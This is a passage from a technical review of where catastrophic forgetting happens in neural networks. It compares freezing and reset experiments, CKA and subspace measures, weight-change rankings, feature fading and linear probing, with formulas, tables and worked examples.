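*Does Continual Learning Equally Forget All Parameters?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) suggests another reason why freezing did so little harm. However many early layers Ramasesh and colleagues froze, they left the final classifier and many batch normalization weights trainable. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each group of weights moves when the task changes, and found these two groups the most sensitive. If they do most of the adapting, the network can learn a new task with its early filters fixed, and the late filters may matter less than the freezing curves suggest.

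The reset results resolve the part of the objection about the classifier, at least for split CIFAR-10, where the task 1 head never changes during task 2. The new head may explain why task 2 was easy to learn, but changes to the old head cannot explain the forgetting. That part of the objection still stands for the distribution-shift tasks, where tasks 1 and 2 share one head, because Ramasesh and colleagues report resets only for CIFAR-10.

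The concern about batch normalization is harder to dismiss. The VGG shows the same pattern without batch normalization, but in the ResNet and the DenseNet, restoring a late stage restores both its filters and its normalization scales and shifts, so the reset does not show which of them caused the forgetting.

Freezing may also be incomplete in these two networks. Ramasesh and colleagues report freezing parameters, which need not include the normalization layers' running averages, so a "frozen" stage could still have adjusted to task 2 images. Training only the normalization weights and the head, with every filter frozen, would show how much of the adaptation those weights can produce alone.

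### Training the new head first

The formula for the gradient shows how a random new head can disturb the backbone. Let $W$ be the head's weights, $f$ the features of an image, $p$ the predicted class probabilities and $y$ the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient that reaches the backbone is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}=W^{\top}(p-y).$$

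Both factors cause problems at the start. The rows of $W$ point in random directions, so the gradient pushes the features in directions unrelated to the images. The error $p-y$ is also large. With five classes and an even guess of 0.2 for each, it is −0.8 for the true class and 0.2 for each of the others, a vector of length 0.89. If training the head alone raises the true class's probability to 0.8 and lowers the others to 0.05, the error's length falls to 0.22, a quarter of its initial value. The gradient shrinks by less than this if the head's weights grow during training, but it now points in directions that separate the new classes.

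Head-first training updates only the new head for up to five epochs. This should avoid much of this early disturbance, which would explain why it reduced forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues concluded that forgetting comes partly from the new head and the backbone adapting to each other.

They also used CKA to compare the head just before full training with the head at the end of it. Five epochs of head-first training raised the similarity from 0.183 to 0.673 in the ResNet, from 0.147 to 0.550 in the VGG, and from 0.162 to 0.700 in the DenseNet. Low scores are expected without head-first training, since a random head has to change a great deal to become useful. The higher scores show that most of the head's learning can happen before the backbone starts to move. CKA on the head doesn't measure how far the backbone moved, so the better accuracy on the old task is more direct evidence that head-first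 training protects it.

### Five depths and five methods

*Same Methods, Different Rankings* varies how much of the network can train across a whole sequence of tasks. It uses an 18-layer ResNet, which has eight residual blocks, and trains only the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight. The datasets are split CIFAR-100 and four sets of small greyscale images: MNIST and QMNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). Each greyscale set is divided into five tasks of two classes. Each combination ran in 11 task orders, and the network was told which task each test image came from.

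Every run used one of five methods meant to prevent forgetting. Online EWC and SI penalize changes to weights that mattered for old tasks. LwF trains the network to keep its earlier outputs on the new images. GEM stores some old examples and adjusts any gradient that would raise the loss on them. The paper describes DER as a method that expands the network for new tasks, but one caption describes it as matching stored outputs.

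The table gives final accuracy on split CIFAR-100 in percent, averaged over tasks and task orders, with average forgetting in percentage points in brackets.

| Trainable blocks | Online EWC | SI | LwF | GEM | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 52 (2) | 57 (4) | 62 (5) | 52 (15) | 63 (2) |
| Last 2 | 59 (2) | 61 (9) | 70 (8) | 55 (21) | 71 (3) |
| Last 3 | 62 (2) | 62 (14) | 75 (8) | 57 (26) | 75 (3) |
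| Last 6 | 64 (3) | 62 (18) | 79 (7) | 61 (26) | 79 (3) |
| All 8 | 65 (3) | 63 (18) | 80 (7) | 71 (16) | 80 (3) |

These figures give an estimate of how much freezing lowers accuracy on the new tasks. With ten tasks, the average best accuracy across tasks is the final accuracy plus nine tenths of the forgetting. Freezing the first two blocks lowers this average by about one point for LwF and for each of the other four methods. For LwF, freezing the first five blocks lowers it by about four points, the first six by about nine, and the first seven by about 20.

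That small drop in accuracy resembles the result on split CIFAR-10, but here the frozen blocks had learned nothing, since they kept their random starting weights through the entire sequence. So a small drop from freezing does not by itself show that task 2 reuses features learned on task 1, because later layers can apparently work almost as well with random early filters. To distinguish reuse from the effect of random filters, Ramasesh and colleagues would have needed a control with the early stages frozen at their starting weights.

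On the greyscale images, making more layers trainable could hurt performance. With only the last block trainable, SI scored 96 percent on MNIST and forgot 4 points. With all eight blocks trainable, it scored 80 percent and forgot 25. One trained block on top of random ones is enough to tell two digits apart, so training the other blocks helped learning little and increased forgetting. On CIFAR-100, the gain in learning from training more layers outweighed the extra forgetting for every method.

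Training more blocks did not always increase forgetting. On CIFAR-100, forgetting with LwF was about the same once two or more blocks could train, and forgetting with GEM was 26 points with six trainable blocks but 16 with all eight. This is consistent with the first-order formula, because freezing a layer removes its contribution to the change in the old loss, whether that contribution is harmful or helpful. In the earlier example with three weights, freezing the early one would have increased the damage from 0.28 to 0.30. It is unknown whether this explains the GEM result.

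The researchers' main claim is that the ranking of the methods depends on the trainable depth. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of method pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Averaged over the 11 task orders, $\tau$ ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST, where about one pair in four swapped, to 0.79 on KMNIST, where about one in ten did. Rankings disagreed most between the shallowest and the deepest settings.

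DER had the highest average accuracy, alone or tied, in 24 of the 25 combinations of dataset and number of trainable blocks. The exception was Fashion MNIST with one trainable block, where GEM reached 97 percent and DER 96 percent. The order of the other methods changed more. On CIFAR-100, SI was third with one trainable block and last with all eight, while GEM rose from joint last to third. Some changes in order are probably noise, because the standard deviation of accuracy across task orders on Fashion MNIST was as high as 8 points, more than many of the gaps between methods. Two runs with the same number of trainable blocks but different random seeds would show how much the order changes by chance.

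To explain the effect of depth, the researchers write $P_S$ for the operation that keeps the trainable weights' part of the gradient and sets the rest to zero. Let $J$ be the quantity being minimized, which combines the new task's loss with the method's penalty for forgetting. If the learning rate $\eta$ is small enough, one step guarantees

$$J(\theta^{+})\le J(\theta)-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert P_S\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

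A step is guaranteed to make more progress on $J$ when the trainable part of the gradient is larger. This guarantee does not extend to accuracy on old tasks, which $J$ accounts for only through the penalty.

The researchers measured this gradient for LwF on Fashion MNIST. It grew as more blocks became trainable, and forgetting rose from 10 points with one trainable block to 21 with all eight. The link between the gradient and forgetting also tightened with depth. Results for the other four methods were broadly similar, with some exceptions at intermediate depths. Part of the gradient's growth is arithmetic, because at any given point, making more weights trainable adds squared terms to the gradient's length and so can't shorten it. The trend is real but doesn't establish that large gradients cause the extra forgetting.

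Two choices limit what the experiment can show about where forgetting happens. The researchers did not include a run without protection against forgetting, so every figure combines the effects of depth and the protection method. They also used the same settings at every depth, and acknowledge that this may explain some of the ranking changes. A penalty strong enough for one trainable block may be badly tuned for eight.

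### A check on medical images

Saqib, Saleem and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the segmentation of medical scans in *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*. Task 1 was to outline the uterus and growths in MRI scans, and task 2 was to outline endometrial tumours in combined PET and CT scans. Their network had an encoder that shrank the scan in steps, a bottleneck at the lowest resolution, and a decoder that enlarged it again. Each task had its own head.

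Each run started from the same task 1 checkpoint. The first trained only the bottleneck, and each later run added the next matching pair of encoder and decoder blocks, moving outwards. Because the bottleneck lies halfway between input and output, each pair contains one earlier and one later block. The experiment therefore varies how much of the network can change, but its results can't be used to rank early layers against late ones.

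The Dice score measures overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1. The table shows one run per setting, all with the same learning rate.

| Trainable part of the backbone | Weights (millions) | Dice lost on task 1 | Dice on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (head only) | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Bottleneck | 5.5 | −0.001 | 0.280 |
| Bottleneck and 1 pair | 19.8 | 0.018 | 0.606 |
| 2 pairs | 33.9 | 0.271 | 0.733 |
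| 3 pairs | 42.5 | 0.632 | 0.786 |
| 4 pairs | 44.2 | 0.635 | 0.815 |
| 5 pairs | 44.4 | 0.638 | 0.838 |
| All 6 pairs | 44.4 | 0.640 | 0.866 |

A new head on the frozen MRI backbone learned nothing useful about PET and CT scans, while on split CIFAR-10 a frozen backbone still provided many useful features for the new head. The two CIFAR-10 tasks use photographs from the same collection, whereas the medical tasks differ in the type of scan as well as the target. The more similar the new task is to the old one, the more of the network one can freeze without losing much accuracy on the new task.

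Forgetting rose steeply between one and three pairs and then levelled off, because the network had little of task 1 left to forget. The number of trainable weights doesn't explain the pattern. Training 45 percent of the backbone's weights caused forgetting of 0.018 on task 1, and training 96 percent caused forgetting of 0.632.

Saqib and colleagues also checked whether the larger regions forgot more simply because their weights moved further. They lowered the learning rate for the five-pair setting so that its weights moved about as far on average as those in the bottleneck-only and two-pair settings. The Dice lost on task 1 was still about 0 for the bottleneck, 0.27 for two pairs and 0.64 for five pairs. Total movement nearly tripled from the bottleneck to two pairs. From two pairs to five, it grew by only 9 percent while forgetting more than doubled, so distance alone is a poor explanation.

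Freezing a block amounts to setting its learning rate to zero, and the researchers also tried reducing the rate without freezing. Before training, they measured how large each block's gradient was relative to its weights, and gave blocks with relatively large gradients a smaller learning rate. With two pairs trainable, forgetting fell from 0.363 to 0.045 on average over three seeds, while the task 2 score dropped only from 0.740 to 0.724. In a comparison with one seed, cutting the learning rate for all blocks to a quarter left forgetting at 0.098, compared with 0.025 for separate rates, even though the uniform cut moved the weights slightly less on average. Most of the movement under the uniform cut was in the outer pair, and the separate rates shifted it to the bottleneck.

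A second test, which started with the same MRI task but moved to a different one, showed the same pattern. Training two pairs instead of the bottleneck alone raised forgetting from 0.059 to 0.638. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers had looked at the test results when choosing which type of MRI scan to use.

Separate learning rates did not help when the whole backbone could train. Average movement per weight fell by 60 percent, but the loss on task 1 stayed at 0.640. In that run, the encoder block nearest the input moved about seven times as far per weight as the bottleneck did. That fits Moser and colleagues' finding that the loss on the old task can curve most sharply in early layers, where small changes do the most harm. The comparison between shared and separate rates is only suggestive, because the full-backbone runs used different training procedures.

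## Measuring which activations and weights change

Researchers can also train the network normally, without resetting or freezing layers, and compare each layer's activations or weights before and after task 2. The two comparisons seem to contradict each other, because activations change most near the output, while convolutional weights, averaged within each layer, change most near the input.

### Comparing activations with CKA

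To compare activations, researchers feed the same $n$ images to the network at both moments and record one layer's output each time. This gives two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. Comparing them entry by entry is misleading, because a network can swap two neurons, along with the weights that read them, and still produce the same output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing how the two sets of activations relate the images to one another. If two images look alike to the layer before task 2, they should still look alike afterwards. Once each column's mean has been subtracted, linear CKA is

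$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for identical activations and 0 if no neuron in $X$ correlates with any neuron in $Y$.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and receives four images: a bright cat, a bright dog, a dark cat and a dark dog. The first neuron outputs 1 for bright images and −1 for dark ones. The second outputs 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After training on task 2, the second neuron outputs 0 for every image. In the CKA between the layer's outputs before and after task 2, the numerator is 16 and the norms in the denominator are $\sqrt{32}$ and 4, so CKA is 0.71. If the second neuron's original outputs had been 0.1 and −0.1, CKA would be 0.99995. A classifier could have used those smaller outputs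 by giving the neuron a larger weight, so a layer can lose all ability to distinguish cats from dogs while CKA stays close to 1.

In their appendix, Ramasesh and colleagues mistakenly square both norms in the formula's denominator. With that formula, the two-neuron layer would score 1/32 instead of 1 when compared with itself. Their main text defines the score correctly, and the scores they plot come close to 1, so the error probably did not affect their results.

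CKA does not change when the activations are rotated, when neurons are reordered, or when all activations are multiplied by one constant. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to make it unaffected by every invertible linear change, because they proved that such a score cannot distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as there are images, as long as the activations vary in as many directions as there are images. Convolutional layers often have that many neurons.

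A rotation or a change of scale can still ruin the predictions of a head that stays fixed. For this reason *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), a study of language models, reports CKA only as a supplement. Its main measure is the size of the change relative to the size of the original activations,

$$r_F=\left(\frac{\sum_x\lVert h_{\text{after}}(x)-h_{\text{before}}(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert h_{\text{before}}(x)\rVert^2}\right)^{1/2},$$

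where $h(x)$ is the layer's output for input $x$. If every activation doubles, $r_F$ is 1, a change of 100 percent, while CKA does not move. The paper adds that even $r_F$ gives a percentage of change in the representation, which is different from a percentage of lost knowledge.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* describes a case where CKA did not detect forgetting. The researchers trained a toy model with predefined features on five tasks that used the same features in the same way. CKA stayed high, but the model lost an average of 21 percent of its performance on earlier tasks. Newly trained linear probes lost almost none. The features had grown by about 44 percent, so the old readouts, which had been fitted to smaller values, were no longer accurate.

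Subtracting the column means also hides a constant added to a channel's output for every task 1 image. Changes in batch normalization's running averages may add such a constant. CKA measured before the next nonlinear function would not detect it, even though that function can turn it into a difference that varies between images.

### Late activations change most

Ramasesh and colleagues compared the activations for task 1 images before and after training on task 2. CKA stayed high in the early stages and fell in the late ones, for the VGG and the ResNet on split CIFAR-10 and for all three architectures on the distribution-shift version of CIFAR-100. The same happened on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with images of men in one task and women in the other. The network had to detect a smile or an open mouth. They also report the pattern for ImageNet but plot no curve for it.

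The size of the drop varied widely. Scores range from roughly 0.2 to 1 on split CIFAR-10 but stay above about 0.7 on the distribution-shift tasks and CelebA. Those two settings keep the same outputs across tasks, so the late layers can presumably keep sorting images into the same categories, whereas split CIFAR-10 replaces all the categories.

High scores in the early stages are less informative than low scores in the late ones. A layer near the input preserves much of the similarity between images, and would probably do so even with random filters. The high scores show that the early activations barely changed, but neither they nor the freezing results show that task 2 reuses features learned on task 1. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different datasets end up with similar early layers and dissimilar late ones, so the early layers need to change little for a new set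 of photographs.

CKA also can't show which layer caused a change. A late layer's activations depend on every weight before it, so they can change even if the late weights don't. If every layer changed by a similar amount and the changes accumulated, we would expect the CKA curve to fall steadily towards the output. The resets on split CIFAR-10 rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because the old late stages still worked fairly well on the new early features.

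A large change in activations does not have to cause forgetting. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on a sequence of ImageNet tasks and showed it the same held-out task 1 images after each task. With replay, accuracy on task 1 remained high, but the activations moved further from their original values with every task, faster in late layers than in early ones. The network changed how it encoded the images but kept the relations between them, so CKA was much steadier than the individual activations and the task 1 classes remained visibly clustered.

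The late layers may therefore change most whether or not the network forgets, so a low score there is weak evidence of damage. Si and Qin gave the network each image's task identity, and they note that a shared classifier might produce a different pattern. Ramasesh and colleagues found that replay and penalties on weight changes both raised late-stage CKA, but that increase alone is equally ambiguous.

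### Task 1 images in task 2's subspace

The activations of a layer usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by how much of the variation they account for. Ramasesh and colleagues took the top $k$ directions for two sets of images, stored them as the columns of $V_k$ and $U_k$, and measured their overlap:

$$\mathrm{SubspaceSim}_k=\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert V_k^{\top}U_k\rVert_F^2 .$$

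When each subspace has one direction, the measure is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. Parallel directions score 1, perpendicular directions score 0, and directions 60 degrees apart score 0.25, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5. Unlike CKA, which compares relations among the images, this measure compares directions among the neurons, so it can compare activations for different images.

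Ramasesh and colleagues compared activations for task 1 images before training on task 2, activations for task 1 images afterwards, and activations for task 2 images. In the early stages, all the pairs overlapped heavily. In the late stages, the directions used for task 1 images before task 2 overlapped little with those used for the same images afterwards. The directions used for task 1 images after task 2 overlapped strongly with those for task 2 images, scoring above roughly 0.7 at every stage of the ResNet, although the two tasks share no classes. The researchers call this erasure of the task 1 subspace.

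If training on task 2 leads the late layers of a network to distinguish dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks along four directions, the activations for cat images will also vary mostly along those directions, because the layers now respond strongly along them. The old head relies on other directions, in which the activations no longer vary much. Its output can therefore be poor even if the activations still differ between cats and birds.

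Ramasesh and colleagues compared only the top $k$ directions, so "erasure" is a strong word for what they measured. They chose $k$ so that these directions covered 80 percent of the variation in the final layer, and used the same $k$ at every stage.

| Network | $k$ on CIFAR-10 | $k$ on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 3 | 4 |
| VGG | 4 | 7 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 5 |

The last stage of the VGG has 128 channels, so the comparison leaves out at least 121 directions. These directions account for little of the variation, but a direction with little variation can be all that separates two classes, as the weak neuron in the cat and dog example shows. In the early stages, the top few directions may account for much less than 80 percent of the variation, and they may reflect properties that any two sets of photographs share, such as overall brightness.

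The plotted scores fall only to about 0.3, whereas two random sets of four directions among 128 would overlap by 4/128, or about 0.03, on average. Some of the old directions survive in the late stages, so the erasure is partial even by this measure.

### Weights change in the opposite order

Zhao and colleagues measured the weights themselves. For each group of weights $\theta_\ell$, they took the mean absolute difference between its values at the same point in training on one task and on the next:

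$$C_\ell=\frac{1}{|\theta_\ell|}\,\big\lVert\theta_\ell^{\,t+1}-\theta_\ell^{\,t}\big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $|\theta_\ell|$ is the number of weights in the group and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values. They trained an 11-layer VGG and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, split into five two-class tasks with a single head, without any protection against forgetting.

In the ResNet, the running means and variances of batch normalization changed most. In the VGG, which has no batch normalization, the final classifier changed most. In both networks, convolutional layers closer to the input changed more. The learned scales and shifts of batch normalization followed the same pattern. Most of the change came right after a task switch and settled within a few epochs. Within each layer, a small number of filters accounted for much of the increase.

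The groups of weights that changed more than average held only 0.15 percent of the ResNet's weights. Zhao and colleagues attribute forgetting mainly to these few sensitive weights and use the ranking to choose which ones to retrain on a small set of stored images.

The ranking was the same on a set of medical images and with replay. It changed in domain-incremental learning, where the network learned the same seven kinds of object first as sketches, then as cartoons, paintings and photographs. The final classifier, which had been among the parts that changed most, now changed no more than the first convolutional layer, and possibly less. Zhao and colleagues propose that weights change most when they are close to the part of the task that changes, whether input or output. New classes change what the network must output, so the classifier has to change, while a new style of image changes the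 input but not the classes.

Ramasesh and colleagues measured how far the weights of each stage moved during task 2 on split CIFAR-10. They found no sign that the late stages moved more than the early ones. By mean distance, the late stages moved less, though Ramasesh and colleagues do not say what they averaged over. The networks whose late activations changed most were not the ones whose late weights changed most.

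They also showed how weight orthogonalization lets weights change without any forgetting. They froze a small network's features after task 1 and rotated the task 2 features to be perpendicular to the task 1 features. Training on task 2 then changed the final layer's weights substantially, but the predictions for task 1 images stayed the same because each weight update was a combination of task 2 features, and so had a dot product of zero with the task 1 features.

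### How both rankings can hold

Zhao and colleagues' average counts every weight equally, and late layers have far more weights. In a standard 18-layer ResNet, the first stage has about 147,000 convolutional weights and the last about 8.4 million. Suppose task 2 changes each weight in the first stage by 0.004 and each weight in the last by 0.001. The total distance a stage moves is the change per weight times the square root of the number of weights. The first stage therefore moves 1.5 and the last moves 2.9, almost twice as far despite its smaller average change.

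The effect on the activations depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. A neuron in the first stage adds up 576 weighted inputs, and most neurons in the last add up 4,608. If every input is 1 and all the weight changes have the same sign, the neuron's output shifts by 2.3 in the first stage and by 4.6 in the last. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shifts are only 0.10 and 0.07. A late layer can therefore change each weight less than an early layer does and still alter its output more, provided the changes reinforce each other. Gradient descent tends to produce changes that do, because it updates all of a neuron's weights in response to the same errors.

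A change of 0.001 may also be a larger fraction of a late weight than of an early one. Common initialization schemes set the size of a neuron's starting weights in proportion to one over the square root of its number of inputs, so weights in the last stage start out nearly three times smaller than those in the first. Zhao and colleagues did not divide each change by the size of the weight, so this alone could account for part of the trend they found.

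This is an inference that none of these studies tested, and the numbers for the size of the change are invented. A direct test would record three things for each layer in the same run: the total distance its weights moved, the change in its output for a fixed input to that layer, and the accuracy recovered by resetting it. Keeping the input fixed would separate the layer's own contribution from the changes it inherits from earlier layers.

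The weight measurements complicate the account suggested by Moser and colleagues' curvature figures, in which late layers cause more forgetting because they move further. The resets on split CIFAR-10 show that late layers cause most of the forgetting. If early weights are more sensitive and also move further on average, the late layers must either move further in total, as in the example, or move in more harmful directions, and the average movement per weight measures neither.

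An experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps show how much the early weights matter. They trained the ResNet on the five CIFAR-10 tasks with replay and froze one part of it after task 1. The table gives accuracy in percent over all classes seen so far.

| Frozen part | After task 2 | After task 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 57.0 |
| First convolution | 79.6 | 55.6 |
| Stage 1 | 78.9 | 52.8 |
| Stage 2 | 78.9 | 56.6 |
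| Stage 3 | 80.4 | 56.5 |
| Stage 4 | 80.7 | 54.0 |

After two tasks, freezing any part lowered accuracy by less than two points, which agrees with the experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues. After five tasks, freezing stage 1 lowered accuracy by 4.3 points and freezing stage 4 lowered it by 3.0. The standard deviations are around 2 points, so the order of these two stages is uncertain. But stage 1 holds only about 1.3 percent of the network's weights and stage 4 holds 75 percent, so the ability to change a weight matters far more in stage 1 than in stage 4. The result suggests that experiments with two tasks underestimate how much early layers need to change over a longer sequence. The experiment does not show that changes in stage 1 damage old tasks, because it measures the overall accuracy of a network with replay, which reflects both learning and forgetting.

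### Following single features

CKA and subspace similarity each reduce the change in a whole layer to one number. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* breaks the change down into separate features, using the common assumption that a network encodes each feature as a direction in a layer's activations. The feature vector $\phi_i$ points in that direction, and its length measures how strongly the layer encodes the feature. Training on a new task can rotate this vector or change its length.

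A layer often encodes more features than it has neurons, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and reading one feature picks up noise from the others. The researchers measure how cleanly a layer encodes a feature by its allocated capacity,

$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i^{\top}\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i^{\top}\phi_j)^2},$$

which is 1 if the feature's vector is perpendicular to all the others. Two vectors of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If the first one shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 and that of the second rises to 0.94. The shrinking, which the paper calls fading, has made the first feature harder to read and the second easier, though neither has changed direction.

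Forgetting can therefore happen in two ways. A feature may lose capacity because it weakens or comes to overlap with others, so later layers cannot fully recover it. Or the feature may stay intact while the weights that read it no longer match it, and a new readout can fix this.

Because the features of a real network are not known in advance, the researchers used a crosscoder to find them. A crosscoder is a small network that learns one shared dictionary of features for several checkpoints, along with a separate vector for each feature at each checkpoint. Their vision transformer had six layers and a separate head for each of its five CIFAR-10 tasks. After the last task, they trained crosscoders on the first, fourth and last layers. Each crosscoder had 192 features for 128-dimensional activations and could use only six at a time. For each task, they then followed the five features that mattered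 most to its classifier.

In the last layer, the vectors for important features grew longer while the network learned their task and shrank during later tasks. Their directions overlapped no more than before, so the problem was shrinking rather than increased overlap. To test whether mismatched readouts could explain the lost accuracy, the researchers built new heads from the features' current vectors, giving each feature its original importance. The new heads restored accuracy on task 1 but helped only slightly on the others, which suggests that most of the damage was in the features themselves. Task 1 may be an exception because it shares features with task 2.

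The important features also grew longer in the first and fourth layers, which gained capacity. CKA does not change if all the features in a layer grow by the same factor, so early layers can look stable while they are changing. The growth also suggests that the features faded in the last layer because of changes between the fourth layer and the last, since the earlier layers were encoding their own features more strongly. These findings depend on the crosscoder, which approximates the network's features. Its training penalizes long feature vectors, and another dictionary might divide the activations differently.

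When all the tasks shared one head, fading was milder and overlap between features grew more. The cause of forgetting in the last layer may therefore depend on whether the old classes compete with the new ones.

The researchers used their toy model to study depth separately. The model compressed 80 known features into 20 dimensions and learned five tasks in turn. They made it deeper by adding linear layers, which did not let it compute anything new. When the tasks shared features but used them differently, the deeper versions lost nearly all of their features' capacity. When each task had its own features, the features kept more of their capacity, but their vectors grew longer and the readouts for earlier tasks still failed.

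They conjecture that fading is more likely in a deep network, because any one layer alone can shorten a feature's vector, while keeping its direction requires all the layers to stay coordinated. If each of six layers passed on a feature at 90 percent of the strength it received, the last would encode it at 53 percent of its original strength. Changes too small to notice in any one layer could therefore produce a large change near the output. The vision transformer does not fit this explanation, however, because its early layers strengthened their features.

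### Falling effective rank

Another way to describe a layer's change is to count how many directions it uses. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, measured this with the effective rank. If a matrix has singular values $\sigma_i$, which are its strengths along separate directions, then

$$\mathrm{eRank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

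Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give 1.9, because one direction dominates. Zhu and Jin measured the effective rank of the weights throughout each network and of the activations of the layer just before the head.

They trained two networks on handwritten digits split into five two-class tasks. One was fully connected, and the other was convolutional with a recurrent unit, whose gates control how much of an earlier state it keeps. They also trained an 18-layer ResNet and a larger recurrent network on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks of five classes. Each network learned its sequence with plain training, with LwF, and with replay from 2,000 stored images. They counted the ResNet's first stage as early, its second and third as middle, and its fourth as late.

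With plain training, the fully connected network's activation rank fell from about 45 after task 2 to about 12 after task 4, and forgetting reached 40 percent by task 5. With replay, the rank kept rising and the network forgot almost nothing. The ResNet's activation rank fell almost to its minimum with plain training but stayed much higher with LwF and replay.

Weight rank fell at every depth. In both CIFAR-100 networks, the early layers started at a rank of about 60 and dropped most steeply during the first five tasks. In the late layers, the ResNet's rank fell below 50 by the final task, and the recurrent network's fell from nearly 180 to 70. These figures are hard to compare across depths because a layer's rank cannot exceed its number of output channels. The ResNet's first stage has 64 channels, so a rank of 60 is close to the maximum, while its last stage has 512, so a rank of 50 is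 under a tenth of the maximum. To deal with this, Zhu and Jin also divide each rank by the layer's highest rank so far, which shows how much the layer has lost since its peak but not how far it is from its maximum possible rank.

They conclude that this collapse drives forgetting. The two often occur together in their results, but there are clear exceptions. The ResNet trained with LwF had the worst collapse in early-layer weight rank of any model, yet its accuracy late in the sequence was nearly 60 percent, compared with about 20 percent for plain training. The small recurrent network had a low activation rank under all three methods, but it forgot much less with replay. A falling weight rank in the early layers is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has forgotten.

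A separate doubt is that Zhu and Jin's CIFAR-100 evaluation may have restricted each image to the five classes of its own task, although they describe the test as class-incremental, with one head for all 100 classes. In a class-incremental test, a network that remembered only the last of 20 tasks would score at most 5 percent on average. Plain training scored about 20 percent, the score expected from guessing among five classes. With replay the networks scored nearly 80 percent, far above the 49.8 percent that van de Ven and colleagues' smaller network reached when it trained on all the classes together. If the evaluation was restricted in this way, the results provide little evidence about competition between old and new classes.

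Effective rank also cannot show whether one set of directions has replaced another. A layer that swapped all its task 1 directions for an equal number of task 2 directions would keep the same rank but could forget task 1 completely. Ramasesh and colleagues found this kind of change in the late stages on split CIFAR-10. Zhu and Jin acknowledge that they did not measure whether the subspaces still align. They also measured activation rank only in the layer before the head, so their study cannot show at what depth the activations begin to narrow.

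## What a new classifier can still recover from each layer

Linear probes test whether the old classes can still be told apart from a layer's activations. Measuring how much the activations changed doesn't settle this, because they can change a great deal while the classes stay easy to tell apart, or keep a high CKA score while an important distinction disappears.

### Two kinds of forgetting

To probe a layer, researchers freeze every weight at a chosen checkpoint and run the old task's training images through the network. They record the layer's activations for each image, often averaging each channel over its grid. They then train one linear layer to predict the old labels from these activations, and measure its accuracy on test images. They do this for the checkpoint saved right after the old task, and again for a later one. If $h^{a}_\ell$ and $h^{b}_\ell$ are the activations of layer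 $\ell$ at the earlier and later checkpoints, and $W^a$ and $W^b$ are the best linear classifiers for each, feature forgetting at that layer is

$$F_\ell=\mathrm{acc}\big(W^{a}h^{a}_\ell\big)-\mathrm{acc}\big(W^{b}h^{b}_\ell\big).$$

Output forgetting is measured with the network's original head at both checkpoints, so it also includes any accuracy lost because the features changed while the head stayed the same.

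Suppose a backbone ends in two neurons. Cat images produce (1, 0) and dog images (0, 1), and the head uses the first neuron as the cat score and the second as the dog score. If training on task 2 swaps the neurons' roles, so that cats produce (0, 1) and dogs (1, 0), the old head gets every image wrong, but a probe with crossed weights gets every image right. Output forgetting is 100 points and feature forgetting is zero. If instead every image produces (1, 1) after task 2, the old head scores 50 percent, which is chance, and no probe can do better. The old head is therefore less accurate in the first case, even though that is the only case where a new head can restore full accuracy.

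Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) use a similar reordering of features in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* to argue that ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of lost knowledge. A probe is also biased, because it trains on the old task's labelled images and may succeed by using features that the network learned from other tasks or never learned at all.

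### One linear model for the whole network

Ramasesh and colleagues had already run a similar test in their 2020 preprint. After both tasks of split CIFAR-10, they trained a linear model to sort task 1 images into their five classes, using activations from throughout the network at once. As a control, they trained the same kind of model on the activations of an untrained network. The table gives task 1 accuracy in percent.

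| Network | Own head, before task 2 | Own head, after task 2 | Linear model, after task 2 | Linear model, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.14 | 59.24 | 75.92 | 41.98 |
| VGG | 79.70 | 58.77 | 78.96 | 54.3 |
| DenseNet | 86.9 | 47.54 | 80.2 | 44.7 |

The linear model recovered 93 percent of the lost accuracy in the ResNet, 96 percent in the VGG and 83 percent in the DenseNet. Untrained networks served as a control because a network has far more activations than an image has pixels, and spreading data over many dimensions can make classes separable without any learning. Linear models did much worse on the untrained networks than on the trained ones, so this effect alone can't explain the recovery. Accuracy on the untrained networks was still far above the 20 percent expected from guessing, and a linear model on an untrained VGG did almost as well as the trained VGG's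 own output after forgetting.

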